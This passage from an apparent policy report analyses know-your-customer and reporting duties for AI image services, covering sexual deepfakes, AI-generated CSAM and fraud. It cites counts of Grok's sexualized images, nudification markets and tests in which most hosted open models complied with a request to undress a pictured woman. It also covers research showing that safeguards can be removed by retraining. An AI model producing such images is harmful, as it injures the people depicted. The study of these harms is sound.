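The recipients also use the reports differently. FinCEN keeps SARs in a database that 464 agencies can query directly, and officials ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. An unread SAR takes little of investigators' time and can stay in the database until someone needs it. NCMEC sends each report to a police force as a tip that someone should assess, because any of them might concern a child in danger. The bank system can therefore work with a much higher share of useless reports.

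Feedback is poor in both systems, though for different reasons. Banks complain that they rarely learn whether a SAR helped. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC and the police avoid telling companies plainly how to write better CSAM reports, because a court might then treat the companies as agents of the government. The 2026 Senate inquiry provided some of the missing feedback by publishing each company's failings. NCMEC said in August that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting.

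### When the crime depends on consent or on what happens next

Sexual deepfakes of adults would be much harder to report well than CSAM, because the service usually doesn't know whether the person in the picture consented.

Whether the police act on reports depends heavily on what triggers the duty to report. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 bikini requests were made with the woman's consent. If the law required a report only when the service knew of a crime, the service would probably report nobody. If "reason to suspect" were enough, a cautious service would report all 100, and the police would receive the names of 60 people who had done nothing wrong. Few forces would have time to ask all 100 women whether they had consented.

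The US federal offense covers publishing a sexual deepfake, but the service that generates it usually sees only its creation. A service that reported someone for making a picture might therefore be reporting something that was not yet a federal crime and might never become one. In England and Wales, a 2025 law also covers creation without consent, which would make an early report more useful there.

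A reporting duty triggered by a complaint would avoid some of these problems. A classifier cannot tell whether the woman in a picture consented, but if she told the service that she had not, the service would have reason to suspect a crime. It could then preserve the prompt, the photograph and the account details, and send them to the police if she wished. She would first have to find out that the picture existed and which service had made it.

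A procedure from the bank system might help with the second difficulty. Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask FinCEN to circulate the name of someone they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and banks check whether that person has an account. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organizations, and banks found 64,259 matches.

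Police with a fake nude could similarly ask every large image service whether it had made the picture. To answer, a service could store a fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself. A 256-bit fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the 4 billion images people make with OpenAI's models each week would need 128 gigabytes, or less than 7 terabytes for a year. That would fit on a single hard drive, though the service would also have to record which account made each image. The police might need a warrant to see the user's name and prompts, and heavy cropping could defeat the match. The search would also find nothing if the picture came from a downloaded model. But it would give the police information about people they had a reason to investigate, instead of a stream of suspicions about other users.

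Reports about adult victims would also have no obvious recipient, because NCMEC deals with children and no American body does the same job for adults. If reports went directly to local police, each force would have to judge whether they were worth pursuing, and victims might live in a different state from the person who made the picture. A new clearinghouse could sort the reports, but it would need money and staff, and probably the same legal caution as NCMEC.

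The authorities already receive reports of fraud from the firms that move the money. In November 2024, FinCEN asked banks to mark suspicious activity reports about deepfake fraud with a standard phrase so that investigators could find them. A bank can see an 80-year-old customer sending her savings to a stranger, which is much stronger evidence of fraud than a clip of a finance minister praising an investment.

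Speed makes a large difference in these cases. FinCEN runs a program that helps victims of online fraud by asking foreign authorities to freeze stolen money. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, and its partners froze half the money. About a quarter had gone back to victims by the end of the year. These were selected cases, so the recovery rate would not apply to fraud in general, but it is far above the 0.2 percent in the UN study. The program starts with a victim and a payment, and a report from an image generator would usually have neither. The generator's records might still help later if investigators found the clip and wanted to know who made it.

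## How much abuse passes through services that could check customers

Image services can report only the abuse that passes through them. Nobody has measured what share of all abuse that is, and it is probably the most important unknown in the dispute. Researchers can count pictures on public websites, downloads of adapters and posts on forums, but they can rarely tell from a picture whose computer made it.

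Let *h* be the share of abusive images made on services that would check their customers, and *s* the share of those images that the check would prevent. Total abuse then falls by *h* × *s*. To use invented numbers, if *h* is 80 percent and *s* is 50 percent, abuse falls by 40 percent. If *h* is 10 percent and *s* is still 50 percent, it falls by 5 percent.

Many more services could check their customers than would actually do it, and the gap matters most for sexual deepfakes of adults.

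### Counting Grok's pictures

Because Grok's account on X posts its pictures publicly, outsiders had an unusual chance to count abuse at a hosted service. Demand rose sharply on December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

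The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized. That scales up to about 3 million sexualized images. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000. Because this estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

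Sampling error hardly affects the 65 percent, but CCDH's definition of a sexualized image does. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent. CCDH also could not separate edited photographs from pictures of invented people. Some of the 3 million images were probably harmless.

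Two smaller samples suggest that a large share of the images were requested without the consent of the people shown. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. When someone called on Grok in a reply, the original post was someone else's 97.5 percent of the time. That figure covers all requests, of which perhaps a quarter were for images. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher in Dublin asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The researcher may have looked in places where abuse was common, so the proportion might not hold for Grok as a whole.

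Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualized Grok images an hour, also looked at the other top five sites for such images. They averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or for all five together. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure, which would mean that Grok made about 85 times as many as the five sites together. If each site averaged 79, Grok made about 17 times as many as the five together.

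| Count | Period | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Dec. 29–Jan. 8 | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec. 31–Jan. 8 | 525,000 images, using AI models | At least 41% sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours, Jan. 5–6 | Images posted by Grok's account | 85% sexualized, or 6,700 an hour |
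| Bouchaud | Dec. 25–Jan. 1 | 20,000 images, without a content filter | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

Oh's numbers imply that Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in total, while Conger and colleagues' imply about 20,000. Oh's figure may be lower because Oh collected only part of the output or picked a quieter day. All four counts leave out Grok's separate app. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, said that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

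Still, a large hosted service with weak rules can clearly produce far more abuse than specialized websites publish. Many of its users also seem to have been fairly casual. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 people, an average of between two and three each, though the sample was incomplete and some of these people surely made more.

This strengthens the case for identity checks less than it might seem to. Grok made these pictures because its rules allowed them, and a company willing to check identities would probably also be willing to refuse the requests. Once it refuses, an identity check can deter only the abuse that gets past the filters. So even if *h* was high for a few days in January 2026, it would probably be much lower if the large services followed the law.

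### Businesses that could check but don't want to

A man whose request ChatGPT refuses can upload the same photograph to a nudification service. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of these services built on open-source models, and more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes. Some nudification sites charge as little as six cents a picture, according to an audit of 20 sites cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026).

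The operators already know a fair amount about their customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an Indicator audit of 85 nudification sites, 53 of which let visitors sign in with a Google account. Customers pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and some services track who recruited whom. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) identified 54 nudification apps promoted in six Reddit communities. Of the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of these apps, only one mentioned consent, and two-thirds contained a referral link, which can earn the person who shares it free credits.

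An operator that can credit a customer for bringing in a friend could also record the customer's name, but has little reason to.

Estimates of the size of this market are rough. Indicator estimated that the 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month in the first half of 2025 and might be earning up to $36 million a year. If customers paid an average of 50 cents a picture, which is an invented figure, $36 million would buy 72 million pictures a year, or about 2.2 million every 11 days. That is not far below CCDH's estimate for Grok. The real number could be several times lower or higher, but the calculation shows why Oh's comparison may mislead. Nudification services deliver their pictures privately, so a count of what websites publish would miss most of them.

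There is some evidence that teenagers find these tools through ordinary channels. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and 2 percent, about two dozen people, said they had made a deepfake nude of someone. Most of them had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media, none of which requires a graphics card or technical skill. This is a small group, and others may not have admitted making one.

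These services could check their customers, but under a KYC law they would add nothing to *h* unless someone could make them comply.

### What the pictures on 4chan reveal about their origins

Cui and colleagues give the most direct evidence of which models people use. They collected posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026, on 4chan's *Adult Requests* board, where people post a photograph and ask others to undress the person in it. They used software to identify 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos, and a commercial detector from Hive to estimate which model had made each one.

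The detector attributed 42 percent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 percent to Flux, another open model. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, which is also open. The detector can make mistakes, especially with models that people have modified, but open-weight models account for a clear majority of both the images and the videos.

The detector can't distinguish images made by a nudification website running Stable Diffusion from those made with it on a home computer, so this majority doesn't show that most of the images were made at home. Cui and colleagues also excluded 2,363 images from this part of the analysis because the detector handles them badly. These were real photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, which is the main product that nudification services sell. Excluding them may make home use look more common than it is.

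People on 4chan are also more technical than most. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 posts from a thread on a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Nearly 90 percent of reactions to shared adapters were positive, while 30 percent of reactions to commercial nudification products were negative.

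Even so, Grok made up 12.9 percent of model mentions in that thread, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7 percent. The comparison probably understates the use of Stable Diffusion, since people often refer to modified versions by other names. But it suggests that people who know how to run a model at home will still use a hosted service when it lets them.

### Fifteen million downloads

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best measure of how far the means of making deepfakes at home have spread. The researchers searched Civitai for models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, most of them adapters. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also checked by hand a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of those depicting identifiable people, 96 percent depicted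 women.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar total, 33,804 adapters of real people among 221,304 items on Civitai, so the count of models is fairly reliable.

The downloads are harder to interpret, because someone might download 50 adapters and use none, or make thousands of pictures with one. The pictures also weren't all sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but they had good reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

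The study also provides little evidence about ordinary victims. Most adapters depict famous people, because training one takes at least 20 or so photographs of the person and other users want to download adapters of celebrities. Cui and colleagues classified 56 percent of the deepfakes on 4chan as showing non-celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so someone targeting a colleague may not need an adapter, and their deepfakes would not appear in a count of adapters.

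Uploading is much more concentrated than downloading. All 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had published 975. Some people who make such models also try to earn money from them. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image models tailored for harmful services, found 1,393 links to outside websites in the descriptions of 5,405 models, including links to payment services and platforms that sell subscriptions. The sellers and their paying customers could in principle undergo identity checks, even if nobody can see the pictures being made.

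### Tools named in child abuse cases

The available data on CSAM tend to reflect whichever kind of tool the source could observe. NCMEC's figures come from companies. The roughly 182,000 reports in 2025 about what users made, possessed or tried to make with AI therefore show that many people try to make CSAM on hosted services, but not how many others never use one.

Evidence from offenders' forums, however, suggests that much of the abuse bypasses services that could check customers. In 2023 the IWF examined a dark-web forum where people had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month, and found that users mostly discussed open models, above all Stable Diffusion. In 2025 the IWF identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before. Its analysts thought that offenders had made some of them by fine-tuning freely available models. But people who join a dark-web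 forum are likely to be more careful and to know more about the technology than the average offender.

Criminal cases involve both downloadable software and online services. The Wisconsin man charged in 2024 allegedly used Stable Diffusion. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court sentenced to 18 years in October 2024, used Daz 3D, a desktop program with AI features, to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, some of which he sold. David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who was sentenced to 40 years in 2023, used a web-based AI application to alter pictures of clothed girls. In August 2024, federal prosecutors alleged that Seth Herrera, a soldier in Alaska, had used online AI chatbots to make abuse images of children he knew.

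Four cases are too few to establish what share of abuse passes through online services, and police are more likely to catch people who leave records with a company. But the cases do show that even some serious offenders against children have used online tools. An identity check might have deterred or exposed such men if the tool's operator had cooperated.

Europol announced in February 2025 that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people in an operation against a website that distributed AI-generated CSAM. The main suspect, a Dane, had made the material himself, and users paid a token sum online for a password. An identity check at an image generator would have covered at most the main suspect, because the users bought pictures instead of making them.

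Fraud is the hardest to assess. Police and banks usually learn about the payment and perhaps the clip, neither of which identifies the generator. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Public accounts describe the trick but generally don't name the software. Without a reasonable sample of cases where the generator is known, any figure for *h* in fraud would be a guess.

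### Where users might go

Age checks on pornography sites are the closest thing we have to a forecast of what would happen if the large services checked identities. About half of American states now require these checks. In a 2025 paper, Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google searches to compare states with and without these laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest that did not comply rose by 48 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 24 percent.

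Many people therefore appear to have moved elsewhere instead of stopping. The percentages don't show what proportion moved, because they have different baselines and measure searches rather than visits. Pornhub, the site that complied, did so by blocking access in most of these states, so the drop includes people who never had the option of showing an ID.

Image generators resemble pornography sites in that users could easily switch to a rival that doesn't check them, but the two differ in other ways. A VPN gets around a state law but not a check that a company applies to everyone, as OpenAI does for its API. Watching pornography is legal for adults, whereas someone making a fake nude may fear prosecution, which gives him more reason to stop but also more reason to avoid giving his name. The large image services already refuse most requests for nudes, so many people who want them have presumably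 moved to nudification services.

A second body of evidence concerns the closure of MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, the law against publishing such images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for effects of these events on three other sites. For each site, they combined data from its other pornographic sections to forecast how its deepfake section would have grown without the events, then compared the forecast with what happened.

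At least one measure rose above the forecast on each of the three sites. 4chan's request board gained about 3,300 posts a week, a site the researchers call Website A gained 737, and the AI-generated section of Website B gained 103. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity around.

Displacement may not explain most of the increase. An earlier study cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted about 48,700 posts on MrDeepFakes, an average of fewer than 200 a week over the site's seven years. Its former users could hardly have accounted for thousands of new posts a week elsewhere unless they became far more active. On Website A, the rise began in March, before the House vote. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would increase posts about deepfakes but not posts in the other sections used for the forecast. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study is good evidence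 that closing one site and passing a law did not reduce activity on the others, but weaker evidence about where people went. It also covers only people who share deepfakes, many of whom already knew how to make them or whom to ask.

The displacement caused by Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people is easier to trace, because files can be matched. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, about 5,000 of the models, perhaps one in seven of those that had been on Civitai, later appeared on Hugging Face. Many others survived elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users shared sexual models almost entirely through a single archive, and that 63 percent of the models shared there had disappeared from their original site at least once. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan discussion of such resources two months after the ban and regard it as possible displacement.

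There is little sign that most of Grok's users moved to 4chan after X restricted image-making. Cui and colleagues began collecting 4chan posts less than two weeks after X announced its technical limits. They found 24,105 deepfakes, as many as Grok would have produced in under four hours at the rate Oh measured. The pictures on 4chan were generally much more explicit, so the two counts don't measure the same harm. Some of Grok's users may have gone to its app or to nudification services, where nobody was counting. But it seems likely that many of them had been joining in with something easy and public, and did not look for a replacement.

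People who can't run a model can also ask someone who can. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests on the board and found a matching reply to 23 percent of them. Three-quarters of the requests were for pictures of people who were not celebrities. On the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 0.4 percent of requests for pictures had a matching reply, but the two studies matched requests to replies differently. An identity check would not reach the person asking, who has no account with any image service.

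A few people learn the technique themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted generated content on that thread, 71 had at first only chatted or asked for things, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others. All of them had already joined a forum devoted to making sexual deepfakes. A nudification service needs only a photograph and a few cents, and a schoolboy turned away by an app might never join such a forum.

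## Who else could be given duties once weights are public

People who avoid the large image services still depend on other companies. A man who makes fake nudes at home probably found his model on a public website. A nudification service needs servers, a way to take payments and a way for customers to find it. Each company involved could take on some of a bank's duties, though most of them know less than a hosted generator does:

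| Possible gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that rents out chips | The account, the payment and the amount of computing | Use of its machines |
| Website that hosts models | Who uploads a file, how they describe it and which accounts download it | A listing or an account |
| Payment firm | The business, its sales and the buyer's card | Payments to the business |
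| App store | The app and who submitted it | A place in the store |
| Search engine or advertising network | Search terms, web pages and advertisers | A listing or an advertisement |
| Developer, before release | The training data and the finished model | Publication of the weights |

### Cloud companies and the single rented chip

Egan and Heim suggested that their cloud KYC scheme start with a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At that threshold, the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023.

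That threshold is far above anything an image-maker needs. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Making one detailed picture with a 12-billion-parameter model takes very roughly 3 × 10^15, so a customer could make nearly 7 billion pictures before reaching the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that training an adapter takes around 15 minutes on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is perhaps 10^17 operations, or one 200-millionth of the threshold.

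Even a nudification business would be a small customer. The earlier rough estimate, which used an invented price, was that 85 such sites make 72 million pictures a year. At five seconds of chip time per picture, that would keep about 11 chips busy.

A government could lower the threshold to a single chip, but the scheme would then cover many students, artists and small companies, and the cloud company would still not know what they were making. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe four roles for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and cutting off those who break the rules. They think a cloud company can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a model or using one, and how much computing the job takes. It cannot check finer details, such as what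 data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. A greeting-card company and a nudification service running the same image model would therefore look much alike to the cloud company.

The United States came closest to a general cloud KYC rule in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and make foreign resellers verify their own customers.

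The identity check did not depend on how much computing the customer bought. A man in Toronto who rented one American chip to make fake nudes would have had to identify himself, unless his provider had an exemption, while a man in Ohio would not. The reporting duty would have covered neither man. Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that the checks would work, because malicious users know how to avoid them.

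In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected the Department of Commerce to issue a final customer verification rule for cloud companies by the end of that year, but it did not. In a copy from March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. A year later, cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

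Since then, American lawmakers and officials have concentrated on China. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would let the government regulate remote access to controlled chips and sent it to a Senate committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The same month, Representative Gottheimer (2026) introduced a KYC bill that would cover only certain foreign entities that train AI models in American data centers.

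A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips going into a data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip with a score of about 15,800. The rule could make some data center operators look more closely at who owns their customers, but it doesn't apply to someone who rents one chip to make pictures.

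Cloud companies could do more about nudification websites without checking customers' passports, because the sites advertise what they sell. Indicator audited 85 of these sites in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. Either company could look at a site's front page and refuse to serve it. The operator could still move, but would have to find a less careful host.

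### The sites that host models

A model-hosting site can often tell what a file is for, because uploaders label files so that people can find them. Most of the Civitai models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were named after the person they depicted. Some of those people were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Civitai could have run the researchers' tag search at any time. But while its rules banned only sexual images of real people, it had to judge how people would use a file after downloading it. Its later ban on all models of real people is much easier to enforce because it doesn't require that judgment.

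Hugging Face, where some of the banned models reappeared, forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names. One model of a young actress had a neutral name that a moderator checking only file names would have missed, but the uploader had stored it in a folder with many pornographic models.

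Hugging Face also runs models for people through Spaces, small web apps that users create and anyone can try in a browser. In this role, it is much closer to a hosted service than to a library of files.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most popular Hugging Face Spaces. Using a language model to review the apps' code, they found that only 3 percent checked the finished picture or video and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. They then gave nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request to undress her. Seven complied. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

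They also set up image-editing Spaces that recorded visitors' requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual ones (about 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. Around 50 of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Very few of the people pictured were recognizable celebrities, though some may have been AI-generated.

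Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 percent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because some visitors may have reworded a request after seeing the error, and people who want to remove a background can use better-known services. But the experiment shows that whoever runs a Space can read every prompt. Hugging Face could require a filter on all image-editing Spaces without identifying their users.

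After the findings came out in July 2026, the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it had reviewed such tools before they became public. Bouchaud and Semenzin had warned the company in advance and included some of its feedback.

Hosts have fewer options for files that people download. Hugging Face's gated downloads require people only to log in and share a username and email address. Identity checks on uploaders look more promising, because so few accounts upload models of real people. Checking fewer than 3,000 passports would cover everyone who uploaded the models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. A host could also ask each uploader for proof that the person depicted had agreed, which most uploaders of celebrity models presumably wouldn't have.

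Strict duties can also make a host leave a country. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because it did not think it could afford to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. British users could still reach the site through a VPN or get the same files elsewhere.

### What card companies have achieved

Payment firms had a large part in Civitai's ban on models of real people. In May 2025 its card processor was about to drop it over adult content. Civitai told users that removing the models was a condition for continuing talks with other payment firms. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act. Journalists and researchers had been reporting on the problem for well over a year without bringing about a ban, and the threat of losing card payments seems to have produced one within days.

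The best-measured case is older and concerns ordinary pornography. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a *New York Times* column about videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed every video whose uploader it had not verified, and the number of videos fell from about 13.5 million to fewer than 5 million. The card companies pushed the site into identity checks without a new law, although most of the removed videos were probably lawful.

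Mastercard then turned this into a general rule. Since October 2021, banks that handle its payments for adult websites have had to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads material and everyone shown in it, and keep evidence of consent. This resembles KYC for correspondent banks, because Mastercard relies on banks, which rely on websites. The rule also deals with consent, which identifying the customer alone does not.

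A nudification service could hardly meet that standard, since the woman pictured usually doesn't know her photograph is being used. Many of these services still take cards, perhaps by describing themselves as something else or sending customers through another business's payment page. A payment firm could check for this by making test purchases. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the large payment firms and search engines asking them to do more, but the letters had no legal force.

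A service that loses card payments may survive by taking cryptocurrency, though a schoolboy with a debit card may not bother to switch. Cutting off card payments has even less effect on free models that people have already downloaded.

Payment firms also tend to refuse too much. In July 2025 itch.io, a store for independent video games, hid all its adult games from search while it dealt with complaints from payment firms. Thousands of games became hard to find, though most presumably had nothing to do with real people. This resembles banks' de-risking of charities and money-transfer shops.

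### App stores, search results and advertisements

App stores can inspect a product before anyone uses it, but their checks have not always worked well. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress people in photographs. It put their combined downloads at more than 700 million, but this is a poor measure of abuse because many people used general photo editors or face-swapping apps for something harmless. Both companies removed some of the apps after the group and reporters contacted them.

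Apple has since banned apps that make intimate images of people without consent, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software. Apple also added a rule against hiding harmful features during review. This is sensible because an app that runs its model on a remote server can look like an ordinary photo editor when Apple tests it and offer different features a week later. The ban is too recent for good evidence on its effects. It also does not cover websites, and Grok was still in the App Store in October.

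There is a little more evidence about search engines. Google said in July 2024 that ranking changes had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70 percent on searches for fake sexual content of named people. The figure is Google's own and concerns finished images. Making the tools that produce them harder to find would be a separate task.

Advertising may matter more than search for some services. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that one nudification site was getting about 90 percent of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram, where it ran thousands of advertisements. Meta sued the company behind the site that June. Blocking every advertisement would have reduced the site's traffic by less than 90 percent, because some visitors would have gone looking for it.

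These measures would do the most to stop casual users like the young deepfake makers in Thorn's survey, who mostly found the tools through such channels. They would do less to stop the people who share adapters on 4chan, who already know where to look.

### Safeguards before release

The simplest safeguard before release is to leave certain pictures out of the training data. In December 2023, David Thiel at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. Developers had used parts of the list to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. The organization behind the list published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models people had already downloaded.

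Developers can also leave out lawful nudity, at some cost to quality. Stability AI filtered it heavily for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and about two weeks later the company released a version with a looser filter. A more careful model also does little good if people prefer an older one, and many users kept the older models. Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when they wrote their 2025 paper.

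How long filtering lasts seems to depend on what the developer filters out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a language model's training data. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than earlier kinds of safeguards did. This is encouraging, but detailed knowledge of biology is probably harder to restore than the ability to draw a body.

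The results for image models are worse. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing pictures of children from training data would prevent a model from producing CSAM. For ethical reasons, they tested a harmless substitute, pictures of children wearing glasses. They found that existing software could not remove every picture of a child from a large dataset, and that even after perfect filtering, retraining could restore a model's ability to produce the substitute pictures. Filtering also made the models worse at producing other harmless pictures of children. They concluded that current filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none.

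Developers can also remove a model's ability to depict a subject after training. Suriyakumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that this ability could return after further training on unrelated, harmless pictures. A hobbyist training a model to produce better landscapes might therefore weaken a safeguard by accident.

Two models did not comply in Bouchaud and Semenzin's test, which suggests that open models can still differ in ways that matter to casual users. But the test used a single request and no retraining, so it doesn't show how long any safeguard would last against someone determined to remove it. Such a safeguard is probably still worth having, because it could stop some people who would give up after one request to a free web app, and it doesn't require anyone to show identification.

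Testing also carries a legal risk, since anyone who checks whether a model can produce CSAM may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government announced a change in the law to let approved AI developers and child-safety organizations run such tests. This would help developers find weaknesses before release, when they can still decide not to publish the model.

### Making the tool illegal

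Where no company can refuse a home user, a legislature can make the user or the supplier liable instead. Under a KYC rule, a company breaks the law by failing to check a customer, even if the customer turns out to be honest. An offense of possessing or supplying a tool requires no checks, so it creates no files on honest users, and it applies to someone working offline. But nobody watches for violations, so the police have to learn about them some other way.

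The Fraud Act 2006 already creates offenses of this kind in England and Wales. It is a crime to possess something for use in fraud, or to make or supply it knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. The act expressly covers programs and data, so someone who keeps a face-swapping program to impersonate a finance minister could commit a crime before contacting a victim.

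In February 2025 the British government introduced a similar offense in its Crime and Policing Bill for making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years. That December the government announced plans to ban nudification tools. In the United States, Tennessee made it a felony from July 2025 to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM.

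Under an offense of possessing an adapter trained to produce CSAM, prosecutors could charge a man who had deleted his pictures but still had the adapter on his computer. They would need to prove what the adapter was for and that he knowingly had it, but not that he had ever used it. A website that supplied the adapter could also be liable, which gives it a reason to check its files.

These offenses depend on distinguishing specialized tools from general ones. Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses, so the offenses don't cover people who merely possess it, or the artists and hobbyists who use it. If general models become good enough at editing a single photograph, fewer offenders will need a specialized tool, and prosecutors will have to rely more on laws against the pictures themselves. The creation offense in England and Wales, in force since February 2026, applies whatever software the person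 used.

The European Union has gone further with general tools. Its ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems designed to make sexual images without consent or to make CSAM. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The EU's AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but its prohibitions still apply to them. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

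Regulators will have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard in a model that anyone can retrain. Most developers could probably comply if a filter only has to work when the model is released. If users must also be unable to remove it, the findings of Cretu and colleagues suggest that no capable open image model could comply today. Stan worries that a ban aimed at nudification apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. The safeguards test might cover some of those tools, depending on whom regulators treat as the provider.

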